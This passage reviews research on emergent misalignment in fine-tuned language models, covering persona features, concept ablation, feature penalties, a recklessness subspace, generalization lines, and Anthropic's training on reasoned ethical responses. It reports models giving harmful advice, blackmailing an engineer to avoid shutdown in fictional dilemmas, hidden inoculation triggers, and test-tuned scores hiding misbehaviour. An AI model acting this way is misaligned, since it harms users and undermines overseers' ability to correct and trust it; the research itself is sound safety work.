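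The most effective feature, which the researchers called the toxic persona, responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that tell a model to play a role. Several others responded to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. The mixture of active features depended on the training data, so "evil" is too simple a name for what the models learned. Training on obviously wrong advice made a feature for sarcasm in fiction more active, and the resulting models gave more absurd answers. Subtly wrong advice instead made a feature for understatement more active.

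The toxic persona feature could also give early warning of misalignment. When the researchers mixed correct and incorrect examples, misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was incorrect, but the feature's activation had already risen substantially at 5%. The misalignment was easy to reverse. Training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, and similarly brief training on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. But the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code, so the habit of writing insecure code and the misaligned persona seem partly separate.

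### When personas become harder to tell apart

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that fine-tuning both selects a darker character from the model's repertoire and damages the repertoire itself, so that the model becomes worse at keeping characters distinct and consistent. On the persona account, the repertoire remains intact.

Researchers asked models from four families to play 100 characters, such as a guide to Himalayan plants, and to answer 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5. Each character answered each question ten times. GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. Its answers also became less repeatable. Averaged over the four families, the researchers' measure of repeatability fell by 75% after fine-tuning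 on insecure code and by 60% after secure code, so most of the instability seems to come from fine-tuning in general. GPT-4o still got all 300 answers right on a simple task in the same format, so the models had not simply lost the ability to follow instructions.

The researchers then recorded how one model, Qwen3-235B, represented 1,000 characters, and calculated how many directions the differences between them effectively occupied:

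PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th independent direction. If the variance is spread evenly over ten directions, PR is 10, and if it all lies along one, PR is 1. In the final layer, PR was 10.5% lower after insecure code and about 3.5% lower after secure code. Moving every character by the same amount towards a villain would not change PR at all, so this result does suggest some loss of distinctions. But over all 94 layers, the average difference between the two fine-tuned models was only half a percentage point, and there was only one training run of each kind.

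Such a breakdown could explain erratic answers, but it doesn't by itself explain why the answers turn harmful. Costa and Vicente accept that both processes may occur together. The questionnaires and PR show only what accompanies misalignment, so they support Costa and Vicente's account less strongly than steering supports the persona account.

### Closeness to the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, object to describing the change as a switch to an evil persona. Before fine-tuning each model, they recorded its activations on the training examples and on 822 unrelated prompts, then measured how far each prompt was from the average training example. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and data set, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged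 −0.73. The researchers grouped the prompts and reported the best layer for each combination. Both choices tend to make a correlation look stronger, but the pattern appeared in many layers.

Models that the researchers merely told to be evil did not show this pattern consistently. The correlation averaged −0.08 across four models and ranged from −0.66 to 0.69. Misalignment also fell by about half on average when the researchers changed the format of the training data, rewriting advice as code or code as advice while keeping the content.

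A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing a misalignment direction taken from that model lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing one taken from a copy fine-tuned on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. Removing a direction that carries misalignment after one kind of training can therefore increase misalignment after another.

These findings are evidence against a single direction that works everywhere. They are compatible with a learned character that the model adopts more readily for some requests than others, since a concept can apply by degree. Either way, anyone who wants to remove the concept has to find out how the particular model represents it.

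### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed a method of doing so in 2025, called concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT). Engineers apply it during training, so that the model never comes to rely on the undesired concept. It works as follows:

1. The engineers look for directions that represent undesired concepts, for example by comparing the activations of the original model with those of a fine-tuned model that has become misaligned. They store the chosen directions as the columns of a matrix V, with each column of length 1 and all of them perpendicular.
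2. They fine-tune the original model again. At chosen layers, they replace each activation h with h′ = h − VVᵀh.
3. They stop making this replacement and test the new model, both on the narrow task and on unrelated questions.

The formula extends the one for removing a single direction. Suppose h = (3, 1, 2) and the undesired directions are (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Then Vᵀh gives the amounts of h along the two directions, 2.6 and 2. Multiplying these amounts by V gives (1.56, 2.08, 2), and subtracting that from h leaves h′ = (1.44, −1.08, 0), which has no component along either direction.

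The replacement also affects what the model learns. If a change in the weights moves h along one of the undesired directions, h′ stays the same, and so does the loss. The gradient along those directions is therefore zero at that point, so the model has to fit the examples in some way other than strengthening the concept there.

CAFT cut the number of misaligned answers about tenfold in tests of emergent misalignment, but it did less well in a broader comparison in *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026). In each of that paper's nine set-ups, the training data combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one. In one set-up, the data was harmful advice about extreme sports, written in French, and the model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. On average, CAFT had a worse trade-off between learning the wanted trait and avoiding the unwanted one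 than several other methods, although the uncertainty was large.

One of those methods is inoculation prompting. Engineers add an instruction to behave badly during training and remove it afterwards. The instruction explains the bad examples, as the security course did in Betley's control, so they are weaker evidence of a bad character. But the method works poorly if the original model can't or won't follow the instruction, and CAFT did slightly better in three set-ups of that kind. Inoculation can also leave a hidden trigger. Riché and colleagues found that prompts resembling the instruction, or even negating it, could bring the bad behaviour back.

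### Choosing directions before anything has gone wrong

CAFT's comparison needs a fine-tuned model that is already misaligned, so somebody has to let the training go wrong once and notice that it did. This is practical for insecure code, now that researchers know what to look for, but it offers little protection against a failure nobody has seen.

At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues tested part of a solution by ranking features according to how much their activations changed on the fine-tuning examples, without using the test questions. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. An engineer who read descriptions of those features might have become suspicious. But to test which features caused misalignment, the engineer would still need some misaligned behaviour to measure.

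Knowing the right features may not be enough either, because training can find others. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, compared a model before and after a fine-tune that caused misalignment, and used steering to select the features responsible. They then fine-tuned the original model with a penalty on those features:

loss = ordinary loss + λ Σ ReLU(z − z₀)²

Here z is a feature's activation in the model during training, and z₀ is its activation in the original model. The penalty applies only if the activation rises. For features whose activation falls as a model becomes misaligned, the two terms swap places. At a high setting of λ, the penalty reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of training data, while performance on the narrow task fell by only 4%. That task was to give bad advice or write flawed code, so the method largely separated the narrow behaviour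 from the broad one.

When the researchers trained the model for longer, the misalignment returned. Their evidence suggests the model had begun to use other features or layers for the same purpose. A penalty on known features can therefore suppress one representation of a concept while training builds another.

Simpler precautions sometimes help. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), stopping training early usually avoided emergent misalignment and kept over 90% of the performance on the narrow task. It did not work when the model was trained on bad medical advice, because the model became misaligned as early as it learned the task. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues compared five defences in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) and got the best overall results by mixing in ordinary training examples. They chose examples that an aligned model predicted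 much better than a misaligned one, so this defence requires a misaligned model for comparison.

### A persona subspace found in advance

In July 2026, Nadaf took the directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning to make it harmful. The model generated answers to questions in four domains. Nadaf then ran each answer through the model twice, first after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and then after a description of the same speaker as careful. The answer was identical both times, so the difference in activations came only from the description of the speaker.

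For each domain, Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference, which span a subspace. The subspaces for different domains overlapped by 0.51 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. The model thus represented recklessness similarly whether the subject was code or sport. A similar procedure for writing style produced a largely different subspace.

Nadaf then tested what this subspace does:

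| What Nadaf did with the subspace | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Projected it out of the activations during harmful fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% without projection, 27.5% with a random subspace |
| Added it to the untouched model's activations | Up to 45.4%, rising with the amount added | No misalignment from a random vector |
| Projected it out of the weight gradient during harmful fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% without projection |
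| Projected it out of an already misaligned model as it answered | About a third fewer | Almost no change with a random subspace |

Removing the subspace prevented the misalignment from forming, and adding it produced misalignment without any fine-tuning. This is strong evidence that the subspace plays a causal role in this model. But removing it after the misalignment had formed eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, so the rest may have had other causes within the model.

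The same projection may have had no effect when applied to the weight gradient because it only stopped the weights from changing in ways that write directly along the subspace. The original weights could already write there, and changes elsewhere in the network could give those weights different inputs. The persona could then become more active without any weight moving along its directions. The comparison is not exact, since the two experiments trained different sets of weights.

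Attempts to repair the weights after fine-tuning also failed. In one test, Nadaf removed the subspace from the weights that write to it, then added the persona to the activations again. The same amount as before was enough to restore the misaligned tendency.

The successful projection had a serious drawback because it also stopped the model from giving the bad advice in its training examples. The model's score on the narrow task fell from 0.90 to 0, so the method did not separate the narrow task from the broad misalignment. Nadaf can't tell whether the projection removed a tendency to be reckless or the ability to represent a bad character at all, an ability that a novelist's writing assistant would need.

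All the results come from one model, and its answers did not show Betley's contrast. Nadaf's fine-tunes gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5–8.0% after training on the educational version. A difference in the expected direction appeared only in the gradients at the first step of training. Nadaf found the subspace without a misaligned model, but already knew to look for recklessness.

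### How far a behaviour spreads

Engineers who can't prevent a behaviour from spreading might at least predict how far it will go. In November 2026, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice or to flatter users, varying the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings. They then compared how often each model showed the behaviour in the domain it had trained on (p_in) and in another domain (p_out). For a given pair of domains, the results lay close to a line:

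Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.6 for medical and cooking advice. A model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time should give unsafe cooking advice about 31% of the time. If the medical rate rises to 84%, the cooking rate should rise to about 54%.

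Changing the learning rate or training for less time mostly moved a model along the line, so the behaviour spread less only because the model had learned it less. Restricting the training to the last three layers made the line flatter for unsafe advice. In the example, reducing β to 0.37 would lower the predicted cooking rate from 54% to 45% when the medical rate is 84%, but raise it from 14% to 19% when the medical rate is 16%. A flatter line therefore helps mainly when a model has learned the behaviour well, which is also where Mukherjee and colleagues observed less transfer. For flattery, the choice of layers made little difference, and the behaviour was about as common in new domains as in the original one.

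The lines predicted flattery well even in a model that wasn't used to fit them, explaining a median of 94% of the variation. For unsafe advice, the median was 67%, and some models departed clearly from the shared line. Researchers also have to measure the behaviour in both domains before they can draw a line. They can then estimate how much unsafe cooking advice to expect from the next model, but they need another way to identify cooking as a domain worth testing.

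How far a trained behaviour spreads depends on the context of training as well as the subject. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to show behaviours such as mentioning goblins, each time under one of 15 system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation). Behaviours trained under "You are a helpful assistant" also appeared under other prompts. The further a training prompt moved the model from its default persona, the more the behaviour tended to stay limited to that prompt (a correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in another).

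The researchers tested this relationship by first training a model to respond to a "playful" prompt as it would by default, and then teaching it flattery under that prompt. The gap between the flattery rates under the training prompt and under other prompts shrank from 26 percentage points to 6. This supports the idea that training which alters the default character changes behaviour widely, while training under an unusual role can leave most other behaviour unchanged.

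### Teaching reasons

If the effects of bad examples can spread through a concept of character, the effects of good examples might too. Anthropic tried this after finding that its Claude 4 models, like those of other companies, sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. Its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

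They then produced better responses to the same kind of dilemma by giving the model extra instructions to consider its values and the ethics of the situation. They left these instructions out of the training data. In the new responses, the assistant still did the right thing, but it now often explained why. Training on the best set of these responses reduced misbehaviour to 3%, and a larger set reduced it to about 1%.

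A quite different data set worked equally well with about one twenty-eighth as much text. In it, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. The assistant never faced the dilemma itself and had no chance to blackmail anyone. The most important step in preparing the data was having Claude rewrite each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without this step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

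One possible explanation is that the model learns about the assistant's character. An assistant that ignores a chance to commit blackmail might be honest, or it might not have noticed the chance. A response that explains why blackmail is wrong fits the first possibility much better, so it is better evidence of how the assistant would behave elsewhere. But the rewritten responses may also have been better in other ways. Kutasov and colleagues measured behaviour and did not look for a concept in the activations, so their results do not show which concept the model learned.

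Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AI systems that behave well, also generalised. It reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Training directly on dilemmas like those in the tests carried over much less. It improved the test scores but not the results of separate, broader audits, so a good score became a poor guide to the model's character. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never committed blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not.

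Kutasov and colleagues do not expect even the more successful methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewards cheating. They also found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe. This difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, so a model can learn a detailed description of a good character without fully applying it to itself.
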